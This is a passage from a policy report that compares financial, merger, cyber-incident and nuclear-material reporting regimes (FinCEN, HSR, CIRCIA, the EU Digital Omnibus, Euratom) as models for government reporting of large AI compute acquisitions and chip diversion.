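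Megaspeed replied on 12 November that it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously and would work constructively with the US government. Its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company "welcomes appropriate government scrutiny" and would show that it operated responsibly and within the law. The published reports do not establish that the allegations are true.

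Johari said the same day that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law he would use if the company had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. By 24 November his ministry was checking the matter with other agencies, and he referred questions about a police investigation to the Home Minister.

His first answer depends on what "channel" means. If someone sent the chips on to China, Malaysia's existing controls would apply, provided they were in force by then. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, Malaysia may have had no rule against it. The rental might still have broken US law, under BIS's new reading of its 2023 control, if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing capacity. A declaration of chips imported would help with re-export but not with rental, because the declared number would stay correct as long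 as the chips remained in the building, whoever used them.

In late November the United States blacklisted some companies in the region over smuggling concerns. Malaysia promised to tell data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. An operator following that instruction also has to know whether a blacklisted company is behind one of its tenants.

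### Matching exports with imports

Malaysia's planned declarations would be more useful if someone compared them with the US records. Suppose an exporter reports sending 10,000 H100s to a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, and the subsidiary declares importing 8,000. The other 2,000 may be late, at another site or missing. Either government could notice the difference, but only if it had both reports and they used the same product names, sites and dates.

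Such mirror reports, one from the sender and one from the receiver, would be easiest to arrange for US cloud companies, because their suppliers already have to send BIS the monthly details. For other recipients, BIS would have the quantity on the licence, which may be more than the exporter ships. US cloud companies may also account for a growing share of the chips. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the new rule to favour US operators and operators without Chinese customers.

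So far Malaysia has offered only to answer when the United States asks. That works if BIS already suspects a particular shipment. To find 2,000 missing chips when nobody suspects a shipment, the two governments would have to exchange the figures routinely, and Malaysia would have to collect chip models and delivery dates as well as the number of chips.

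## Financial transactions: one intelligence unit in each country

The exchange of records that could reveal missing chips in Malaysia has a partial precedent in finance. Almost every country has a government office called a financial intelligence unit. It collects reports from banks and other businesses about money that may come from crime, analyses the reports and passes the results to investigators. The units also answer one another's questions.

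The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Under its *Recommendation 29*, as reproduced by its Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, each country should have one unit that serves as "a national centre" for receiving and analysing reports of suspicious transactions and distributing the findings. The unit should also be able to get more information from the businesses that report, and should have timely access to financial, administrative and police records. It can then compare one bank's information about a payment with another's, and with tax or police files.

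### Where countries put the unit

FATF leaves the choice of institution to each country. Egmont Group's *financial intelligence unit*, a page from the units' international association, lists four models:

- An administrative unit sits in a finance ministry, a central bank or an agency of its own. It usually cannot arrest or prosecute anyone, which may make banks more willing to report a customer on thin evidence. The United States and Canada use this model.
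- A law-enforcement unit is part of the police, as in the United Kingdom's National Crime Agency. Investigators can act on a report immediately.
- A judicial unit works under prosecutors, as in Luxembourg, and can quickly call on legal powers to freeze money.
- A hybrid unit mixes these arrangements.

An office that collects reports of large compute acquisitions could be limited to receiving them, or it could also have the power to act on them. S. 5616 would have let its Commerce Department office both receive reports and prohibit AI models, making it closer to a police-type financial intelligence unit than to an administrative one.

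### How reports reach FinCEN

The US unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and others send it two main kinds of report under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest counts of these reports.

| | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
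| What triggers it | more than $10,000 in cash in one business day | the bank's suspicion, usually about $5,000 or more |
| Deadline | 15 days after the transaction | 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect |
| May the bank tell the customer? | yes | no |
| Filed in fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

A currency report requires no judgement about the customer. The bank's software typically flags the transaction. Staff then verify the identity of the person at the counter, record that person's details and those of anyone the cash is for, and file a form with 57 fields. When a customer pays in $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must add the two together if it knows both are for the same person.

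A suspicion report depends on bank staff's judgment of a transaction. The minimum amount is $5,000 for most cases with an identifiable suspect and $25,000 without one, but there is no minimum when the bank suspects its own staff. In urgent cases, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also phone the authorities immediately.

The Act forbids the bank from telling the customer about a suspicion report, because the customer could then move the money or destroy records. It also protects the bank and its employees from lawsuits over the report. Otherwise, a bank would have to weigh each report against the risk of being sued for breach of confidence.

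FinCEN runs the database, but other agencies do most of the searching. FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies direct access, and they ran 2.5 million searches through its search tool in fiscal year 2025. Some federal agencies also download the data into their own systems, where they ran another 61 million searches. Wide access makes the data more useful but also harder to protect. In 2021 a federal court sentenced a former FinCEN official to six months in prison for giving suspicion reports to a journalist.

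Investigators can also use FinCEN to find accounts that no bank had thought worth reporting. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency gives FinCEN the names of people it reasonably suspects of money laundering or terrorism, and FinCEN asks financial institutions whether they have matching accounts or transactions. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive answers.

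### How many reports are used

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the automatic reports in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Financial institutions filed about 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and law-enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal in that time. Even among reports from 2014, which had been available longest, the share was only 7.6 per cent.

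These figures measure use only roughly, because downloading a batch of 5,000 reports counts as accessing all of them, while reading a report's summary on the search screen doesn't count as access. GAO also left out intelligence agencies. When it surveyed law-enforcement agencies, an estimated 91 per cent called the reports important to their work, but 90 per cent could have used ordinary suspicion reports instead, 64 per cent with similar efficiency.

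Data from the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, help explain how the reports can be valued even though most go unread. In about 67 per cent of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a currency report on file. But according to FinCEN, only about 1 per cent of IRS criminal investigations began with a currency report, compared with about 10 per cent for suspicion reports. Investigators mostly look up people they already suspect, and nobody can know in advance whose records they will need.

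The volume is also partly due to the threshold, which the Treasury set at $10,000 in 1972 and has never raised. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

The IRS has evidence against raising the threshold. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that in nearly half of the investigations opened in 2025, the main subject had a currency report under $20,000. According to the IRS, the median amounts in the reports that investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543. This shows that a higher threshold would remove reports that investigators now use, but not that small transactions are especially revealing. In a 2020 review, GAO cited a FinCEN analysis finding that doubling the threshold would have cut the number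 of currency reports in 2018 by 65 per cent. Most reports were therefore for less than $20,000, and a random selection of them would also have had a low median.

GAO's 2020 review also found that direct spending on Bank Secrecy Act compliance at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. This spending was about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. It covered customer checks and training as well as reports.

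The Treasury is considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report. Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the department might also give banks credit for how long they have known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The law required the Treasury to report to Congress on the thresholds by January 2022.

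### Structuring as an offence

Anyone who knows about the $10,000 threshold can try to stay under it by depositing $9,500 on Monday and another $9,500 on Tuesday. Federal law makes this practice, called structuring, a crime even if the money is lawful, with up to five years in prison, or ten in serious cases. If prosecutors had to prove where the money came from, they would need the information that the missing report might have supplied.

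Intent is the difficult part of the structuring offence. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to show only that the person knew of the reporting rule and meant to avoid it. The law has been applied to shopkeepers who earned their money legally, and the IRS seized money from some of them. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing structured money unless it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

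The automatic reports also have a use that GAO's access figures don't measure. Many of the officials GAO interviewed said that criminals become easier to notice when they split deposits to avoid a currency report, a practice called structuring. Financial institutions identified more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year in suspicion reports between 2019 and 2023, and investigators opened such reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. An automatic threshold therefore works best when someone also watches for transactions just below it.

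### Defensive over-reporting

A bank can face a large fine for failing to report, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time and carries almost no legal risk. A cautious bank therefore has good reason to report whenever it is in doubt, which is known as defensive filing. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, and its list of cases includes the American arm of TD Bank.

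The clearest evidence of defensive filing comes from currency reports. Banks may exempt some low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely did so, because exemptions took more time, cost more and carried more compliance risk than filing. As a result, the millions of forms that banks send the government include some that the law does not require. The evidence is weaker for suspicion reports. Their number rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, but an increase in fraud could also explain the rise.

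Feedback could help banks distinguish useful reports from useless ones. But according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, law-enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks.

### Exchange through the Egmont Group

The Egmont Group has 182 member units. One unit typically asks another about a named person or account, and the second searches its records and replies, often with conditions on who else may see the answer. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from abroad, sent 1,115 responses, and made 539 requests of its own. Units also volunteer information, and FinCEN received 888 such disclosures that year.

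Exchanging information can produce results when the facts are specific. Victims reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to one programme that year. FinCEN and its foreign partners froze half of that amount, and about a quarter of the total went back to the victims.

National law often limits what a unit can share, because a unit cannot hand over records that its country's law protects or that it has no power to obtain. The Egmont Group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2017) encourages members to ensure that their national standards do not inhibit exchange, but the group's compliance process does not cover the guidance. The group can suspend a unit for serious failures. In 2017 it suspended Nigeria's unit, then housed in an anti-corruption police agency, over the protection of confidential information and the unit's lack of independence. It lifted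 the suspension in 2018, after a Nigerian law made the unit autonomous.

Malaysia's offer to answer US questions about chips resembles an Egmont request in that both depend on someone already having a suspicion. Finance provides no model for routinely comparing every sender's record with every receiver's.

### The register of companies' real owners

A bank report may name only a shell company, so investigators also need to know who owns or controls it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to give FinCEN a register of companies' beneficial owners. The Act became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. FinCEN issued its rule in September 2022. The reporting requirement took effect in January 2024, and companies that already existed had a year to file.

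Courts blocked and revived the duty several times around that deadline. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, a district court blocked it on 3 December 2024, an appeals court revived it on 23 December, and another panel of the same appeals court blocked it again three days later. The Supreme Court lifted the block in January 2025, but a second district court's order kept the duty suspended until 18 February.

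The Treasury then abandoned most of the requirement to report beneficial owners. On 2 March 2025 it said it would not enforce penalties against US companies, and an interim rule that month exempted them. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already submitted.

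The Treasury's decision did more lasting damage to the register than the courts did. A federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the Act was constitutional on its face, but a petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in August.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn both rules and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that the Treasury has in effect repealed a law that only Congress can repeal. By their count, the rules cut the number of companies that must report from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports that FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027.

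This weakens the argument that a compute duty would be safe once Congress had enacted it. The ownership register had a statute and a final rule, neither of which the 2023 cluster duty had, and it still lost over 99.9 per cent of the companies it covered. The Act let the Treasury exempt companies when reporting would not serve the public interest or be highly useful, and the Treasury used that power to exempt every US company. A court may decide the Treasury went too far. The statute remains in force, so a later administration could restore the duty, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes To The Corporate Transparency Act* points out. But if the deletion goes ahead, that administration will have to start collecting the data again.

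Banks have filed cash reports under the same 1970 Act for more than 50 years, probably in part because they use systems they already run and hundreds of agencies have learned to use the reports. The ownership register required new paperwork from millions of small businesses, and the Treasury stopped enforcing it after 14 months. A duty to report compute acquisitions would fall on a few large companies, so it would annoy fewer voters, but those companies can afford to lobby. Its drafters could make the duty harder to weaken by naming in the statute the companies that no agency may exempt and by setting a minimum period for keeping the records.

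### What carries over to compute

The most useful feature to copy is reporting by the bank as well as the customer. Banks see the transaction and already keep records of it, as do chip sellers and cloud providers. Reporting is also fairly concentrated in finance, where ten institutions filed about 45 per cent of suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). Far fewer companies make large compute sales than file these reports.

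Legal protection for those who report would also be useful for compute reporting, since many data-centre operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. A ban on telling the customer about a report makes sense for suspicious deals but would be pointless for routine notices that the acquirer also has to file.

An offence of structuring (splitting a purchase to avoid a reporting threshold) would fill a gap in the US proposals. A developer that divided 60,000 H100s between two providers for this purpose would break the law even if each contract were lawful on its own and the model harmless. Intent could be harder to prove than with cash, because a shortage of chips is a good reason to use two suppliers, and two contracts are too few to show a pattern. But contracts of that size leave emails and board papers that could be evidence of intent.

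A compute office could also send a name to every provider and ask whether that person or company is a customer, as FinCEN does with financial institutions under section 314(a). Asking about the Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of three operators would reveal all three contracts. This would work only if the operators knew who their customers were and were under the office's jurisdiction.

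Compute reporting thresholds need to be easier to change than FinCEN's, because better chips push purchases over a fixed threshold much faster than inflation pushed cash transactions over FinCEN's. FinCEN can, however, lower its threshold in particular areas for up to 180 days at a time. In September 2026 it renewed an order that requires money-transfer and similar firms in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. A compute office could similarly lower its threshold for a country or type of chip where it suspected diversion.

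A body collecting compute reports would receive far fewer of them than a financial intelligence unit does. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, which would have meant about 60 notices a year under quarterly filing. FinCEN receives nearly 59,000 currency reports a day. A few analysts could read every compute notice, so the low use of cash reports is not a good argument against requiring compute reports. Defensive filing would also be a smaller problem, unless cloud providers had to report any customer they found suspicious.

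Cloud providers would find it harder than banks do to judge what to report as suspicious. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI alone counted 2,795 convictions of people it had linked to bank reports, and investigators and banks learn from cases like these what laundering looks like. Cloud providers have very few known cases of dangerous training runs to learn from. Until they have more, the government would probably learn more from reports triggered by an automatic threshold than from reports based on providers' judgement.

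Secrecy would also be harder to maintain with so few filers. FinCEN can publish yearly totals without exposing any bank's customers, but if only five companies bought large clusters in a quarter, each could subtract its own purchases from a published total and make a fair guess at what its rivals had bought.

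## Merger notices and cyber incidents: one filing for several agencies

Hundreds of agencies use the reports in FinCEN's database, mostly for different purposes. Under US merger law, companies send the same filing to two agencies with nearly the same power over the deal, so the agencies have to agree which of them will act on it. In cyber security, dozens of agencies created their own reporting duties, and governments in the United States and the EU are now trying to let companies file once.

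### Premerger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions before completing them. Both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department receive the notice, as Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026) explains. The buyer and the target normally each submit a form, so the agencies get two accounts of the deal. The parties must then wait 30 days, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026), unless the agencies end the period early.

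The companies may complete the deal without approval if neither agency acts within the 30 days, although the government can still challenge it later. HSR is therefore stricter than a plain reporting duty but less strict than a licensing requirement. An agency that wants to investigate further issues a "second request" for documents, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. To stop the deal, the agency generally has to persuade a federal court.

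Most deals never receive a second request. The agencies' annual reports list 3,152 transactions in fiscal year 2022 and 1,805 in 2023. The agencies issued 37 second requests in 2023, about one for every 49 deals.

Only one agency investigates a given deal. Staff at the two agencies decide which one through a process called clearance, based mostly on experience with the industry. The FTC usually takes drug companies and supermarkets, and the Justice Department takes airlines and telecoms. When both agencies want a case, arguing over it uses up part of the 30 days. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review competition law, recommended a short legal deadline for clearance and suggested nine days.

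HSR filings are confidential, and in 1985 two federal appeals courts ruled that the FTC could not share them with state attorneys general, who also enforce competition law. States that want to see a filing have to ask the companies for permission. In 2025, Washington and Colorado began requiring companies with certain ties to the state to send the state a copy of the federal form. Some companies now file in three places because the 1976 Act did not include the states as recipients, though the two federal agencies still share one filing.

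### Adding up a buyer's holdings

A deal is reportable in 2026 only if it leaves the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the target's shares or assets, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. If the holding is worth $535.5 million or less, the companies must also meet a size test, which broadly requires one side to have annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the deal is reportable whatever the size of the companies, unless an exemption applies.

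The FTC adjusts these figures every year for changes in gross national product. Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* shows that the main threshold started at $50 million, so it has risen by about 168 per cent, while the threshold for cash reports has stayed fixed. Congress set the $50 million figure in 2000, replacing one of $15 million. Filings fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, although a slump in mergers accounts for part of the drop.

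The test applies to what the buyer "will hold" after the deal. Officials therefore compare the threshold with the buyer's "aggregate holdings", the phrase used in Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), rather than with the price of the latest purchase. Under FTC rules, the buyer is the "ultimate parent entity", meaning the company or person that nobody else controls, together with everything it controls. Controlling a company means holding at least half of its voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors.

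Suppose one large company, Alder, buys shares in another, Birch, in stages. No exemption applies, Birch's share price stays the same, and Alder always holds less than half of Birch's shares.

| Purchase | Amount | Group's total afterwards | Does Alder have to file first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, January | $80 million | $80 million | no |
| Alder's subsidiary, June | $50 million | $130 million | no |
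| Alder, September | $10 million | $140 million | yes, because the total passes $133.9 million |
| Alder, the next year | $100 million | $240 million | no, because the September filing covers it |
| Alder, two years later | $40 million | $280 million | yes, because the total passes $267.8 million |

The purchase that triggers the first filing is the smallest of the five. Once the waiting period has ended and Alder has made the September purchase, it has five years from the end of that period to buy more, up to the next threshold, without filing again. (The table uses 2026 thresholds throughout, though in practice they would rise each year.)

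Listed shares the buyer already holds count at their recent market price, not the price the buyer paid. If Birch's shares had risen by 10 per cent before September, the group's $130 million stake would have been worth $143 million. Buying one more share would then have required a filing, although the rise alone would not.

The rules add up asset purchases from the same seller over 180 days. A company that agrees to buy a factory for $100 million in March and another from the same seller for $50 million in July has to file before completing the second purchase.

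These rules total a buyer's holdings in each target separately. A company that buys five unrelated rivals for $100 million each files nothing, although it has spent $500 million in one industry. A total for AI compute would have to combine purchases from different sellers, and HSR exempts ordinary purchases of goods, such as chips.

### Devices to avoid filing

Under FTC rules, officials must disregard any transaction or "other device" used to avoid filing and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Suppose Alder wants $200 million of Birch's shares. It buys $130 million and has a friendly investor buy the other $70 million, under an agreement that Alder will later buy those shares at a fixed price. Officials could treat this as a single purchase of $200 million.

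Under the HSR rule, Alder's offence would be failing to file for the $200 million purchase, whereas the ban on structuring cash deposits makes the splitting itself a crime. Officials would still have to show that Alder meant to avoid filing, but they wouldn't need a criminal conviction.

The civil penalty for breaking the Act was up to $53,088 a day in 2025, or about $19.4 million for a full year. It applies to companies that don't file and to those that file but don't wait. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million to settle claims that the buyers had taken control of the target's business before the waiting period ended. Even a year of penalties is small compared with a merger worth billions. The government can also sue to unwind an illegal merger, which probably worries large companies more.

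### The expanded form of 2025

On 10 February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer merger notification form, the first substantial change since 1978, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal District Court Vacates Expanded HSR Premerger Notification Rule* (2026). The form asked for more documents and for descriptions of how the companies compete with or supply each other. The FTC estimated that it would add an average of 68 hours to each filing. Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026) reports that it added time, cost and complexity.

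The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down the form. The judge found that the FTC had exceeded its statutory authority and acted arbitrarily (Nelson, 2026, *HSR in flux new filing requirements collide with federal court ruling*). A week later the Fifth Circuit appeals court suspended the ruling "until further order", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Merger Filing Update* (2026). The longer form remained in force in late February while the court considered the FTC's request for a longer suspension. Skadden advised companies planning to file in March to consider preparing both versions of the form.

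The lawsuit was over how many questions the FTC could add to the form without going back to Congress. It did not threaten the duty to notify, which comes from the Act itself. A reporting statute that lists the core questions is less open to that kind of challenge, but it makes the form harder for officials to update.

### Many duties to report one cyber attack

In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Agencies had proposed another seven. The department's report, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, found that the requirements differed in what counted as an incident, when the reporting period began and how long it lasted. It recommended a model definition, model deadlines and a model form, and suggested that the government look into a single web portal.

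By then Congress had already added another duty through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed in March 2022. Under the act, companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and finance, report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Once the final rule takes effect, they will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). CISA estimated that its proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). If a company doesn't report, CISA can demand the information, then issue a subpoena and ask the attorney general to enforce it.

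The older duties stay in place. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* gives two examples: defence contractors with security clearance must report incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must file with the SEC within four days of deciding that an incident matters to investors.

Suppose a listed defence contractor discovers an attack at 9 a.m. on Monday and decides on Tuesday that investors need to know. It will have to report to CISA and the Department of War by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its SEC filing is due the following Monday, because the SEC counts business days.

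CIRCIA offers a way to merge some of these filings. A company need not report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) notes that the exception applies only if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. With such an agreement, the contractor could report to the Department of War, which would forward the report to CISA. An agreement with the SEC would probably help less, because the SEC filing is a public notice to investors and leaves out most of the technical detail that CISA wants.

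The Act separately requires federal agencies to send CISA any incident report they receive within 24 hours. CISA could therefore have the Department of War's copy of a contractor's report and still require the contractor to file another, because the two agencies had not signed an agreement. Sharing reports helps the government even when companies still have to file twice, and CISA has to negotiate an agreement with each agency to spare them the second filing.

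### The unfinished CIRCIA rule

Almost none of this is in force. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. Companies had complained that the rule covered too many organisations, required too much sensitive information and did too little to fit in with other reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA announced a new round of public meetings for March and April 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that it held meetings in June.

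The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, where it remained on 10 November. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the Act. Until then, as Mascellino notes, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

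### One entry point for the European Union

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, a bill from 19 November 2025, would amend several EU digital laws and create a single entry point for incident reports under ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency. According to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*, the portal would take reports under four laws: NIS2 (cyber security of essential services), the GDPR (personal data), DORA (financial firms' computer systems) and CER (critical infrastructure). It would not yet take reports of AI incidents.

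ENISA would provide the technology, check that each report was in the right format, and then forward it to the national authority that already receives such reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* adds that NIS2's rules on which incidents to report, when to report them and what to include would stay the same. The Commission's slides for the Council of the EU say there would be no "changes on recipient authorities, their roles or competences." The portal would open 18 months after the law took effect, or up to six months later if it didn't work properly.

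Suppose hackers lock a Dutch hospital's computers and may have copied patient files. Under NIS2, the hospital must send the national cyber-response team a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report after a month. Under the current GDPR, it also has 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority about a breach. The ENISA portal would let the hospital file all of these reports on one website and perhaps reuse some answers across forms. It would still have to meet several deadlines and answer questions from two authorities.

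The limited savings are a common complaint. In *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*, the law firm Slaughter and May asked whether the plan really amounts to "report once, share many". The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE supports the portal in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), but argues that "simplification cannot stop at the portal". It wants one template, matching deadlines and a portal that also covers the AI Act.

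Six governments objected to having an EU-level portal at all. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their case in the Council of the EU's *Non paper* (2026), an informal discussion document from March. They argued that:

- companies trust their national response teams, which help victims as well as taking reports, and a distant portal would weaken that relationship;
- most companies operate in one member state or a few, so a portal designed for cross-border reporting would complicate matters for the majority;
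- a single store of reports from 27 countries would be an attractive target, and if it failed, reporting would stop everywhere.

Under one proposal, an ENISA website would tell companies where to report but would not collect reports itself. Governments would first align their reporting deadlines, templates and definitions.

CENTR (2026), the association of registries that run country domains such as .de and .nl, agrees about the single point of failure. It also points out that an EU company usually answers to authorities in only one member state, so foreign companies that report in several would benefit most. But it supports a full reporting portal in each country and thinks information pages alone would save companies too little work.

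The point about who benefits is persuasive because it follows from how EU law assigns supervision. The security argument depends on the portal's design. If ENISA deleted each report after forwarding it, an attacker could steal much less than from a permanent archive, although an outage would be just as disruptive. A national portal is also a single point of failure, but for fewer companies.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position would replace the ENISA portal with a national entry point in each member state and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position. In July, CENTR thought Parliament was inclined to keep the EU-level portal, so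 it is still undecided who will run the entry point.

### Sharing the filing and sharing the power

Choosing where companies file does not settle who may act on the report. The systems here combine the two choices in different ways:

| | Where the company files | Who receives the report | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSR | one form for both agencies | FTC and Justice Department | the agency that takes the case |
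| CIRCIA, with a sharing agreement | the other federal agency | that agency and CISA | each under its own law |
| Commission's EU proposal | one ENISA portal | the national authorities for each law | those authorities |
| Council's EU position | one portal in each country | the national authorities for each law | those authorities |

HSR works smoothly partly because the FTC and the Justice Department ask the same question about each deal. One statute gives them a single form and waiting period, and through clearance they agree which agency will investigate, which spares companies a second investigation. That kind of agreement would not suit the hospital's two authorities, because restoring its computers and protecting its patients' data are different jobs. The authorities can share a form, but both still have to handle the case.

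Companies also care about what each agency may do with a shared report. CIRCIA bars regulators from taking enforcement action against a company based on information obtained solely from its report to CISA. This makes it safer for companies to be frank with CISA, but it gives a regulator a reason to keep its own reporting requirement. The Act exempts a regulator from this bar if it lets companies meet its requirement by filing with CISA. The regulator can then use the report for enforcement, and the company avoids a second filing but loses the protection. An office collecting compute notices for several agencies would need a similar rule in place before companies first filed.

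## Nuclear material and chemicals: national authorities that report across borders

The authorities that receive merger notices and cyber reports share a legal system. But when nuclear fuel or a dangerous chemical crosses a border, each government sees only one end of the shipment and cannot order the other's companies to answer questions. Governments have mostly handled this by having companies report to an authority in their own country, which then reports to an international body or to its counterpart abroad. Officials can then compare the sender's figures with the receiver's.

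### The Euratom Supply Agency

The EU also has an agency that must sign contracts for nuclear fuel. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) provided for this agency because governments expected uranium to be scarce and wanted all users to have equal access. Chapter 6 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the agency a right of option, which means that producers in the member states must offer it their ores, source materials (such as natural uranium) and special fissile materials (such as enriched uranium and plutonium) before using, transferring or storing them. The agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, including those for material from outside the Community.

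As written, the treaty makes the agency a broker. Users periodically tell the agency what material they need and how they will use it, and producers tell the agency what they can offer. The agency circulates the offers and collects the orders. If there isn't enough material, it divides the supply in proportion to the orders.

The Euratom Supply Agency has operated since June 1960, but buyers and sellers of nuclear material now negotiate directly with each other. The agency's early rules allowed this only when supply clearly exceeded demand, and excluded special fissile materials. New rules in 2021 formally extended direct negotiation to those materials (Euratom Supply Agency, 2022).

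Under the Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), a power company can invite tenders from any supplier and negotiate freely. The parties then have 10 working days to send the signed contract to the agency, which has another 10 to sign or refuse. The contract is void without the agency's signature. It must state the parties, quantity, price, duration, place of delivery and country of origin. The agency can resume its role as broker if it finds that regular supply is in danger, for instance because fuel is available only at excessive prices.

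The power to refuse makes this a licensing system as well as a reporting system. In the 1990s a German nuclear operator, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, challenged the agency for signing a contract only with conditions, which the operator called disproportionate. The European Commission replied that the agency was examining each contract on its terms rather than imposing a rigid quota on all users, according to the text on LawPlayer. The Court of Justice dismissed the operator's appeal in 1999. The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency* page reports that the Commission has upheld the agency in the few appeals it has received.

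Smaller or less sensitive transactions need only a notice:

- For services such as enrichment, where the material goes back to its owner, the parties notify the agency within 10 working days of signing.
- For small quantities, the supplier, importer or exporter files a quarterly statement.
- Traders who deal in ores or source materials among themselves report those contracts monthly.

A company can't avoid the signature requirement by calling a purchase a service. A contract that covers both enrichment and the supply of uranium counts as a supply contract, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Contract management*. Supply also includes loans and leases, so the system covers material the user never owns.

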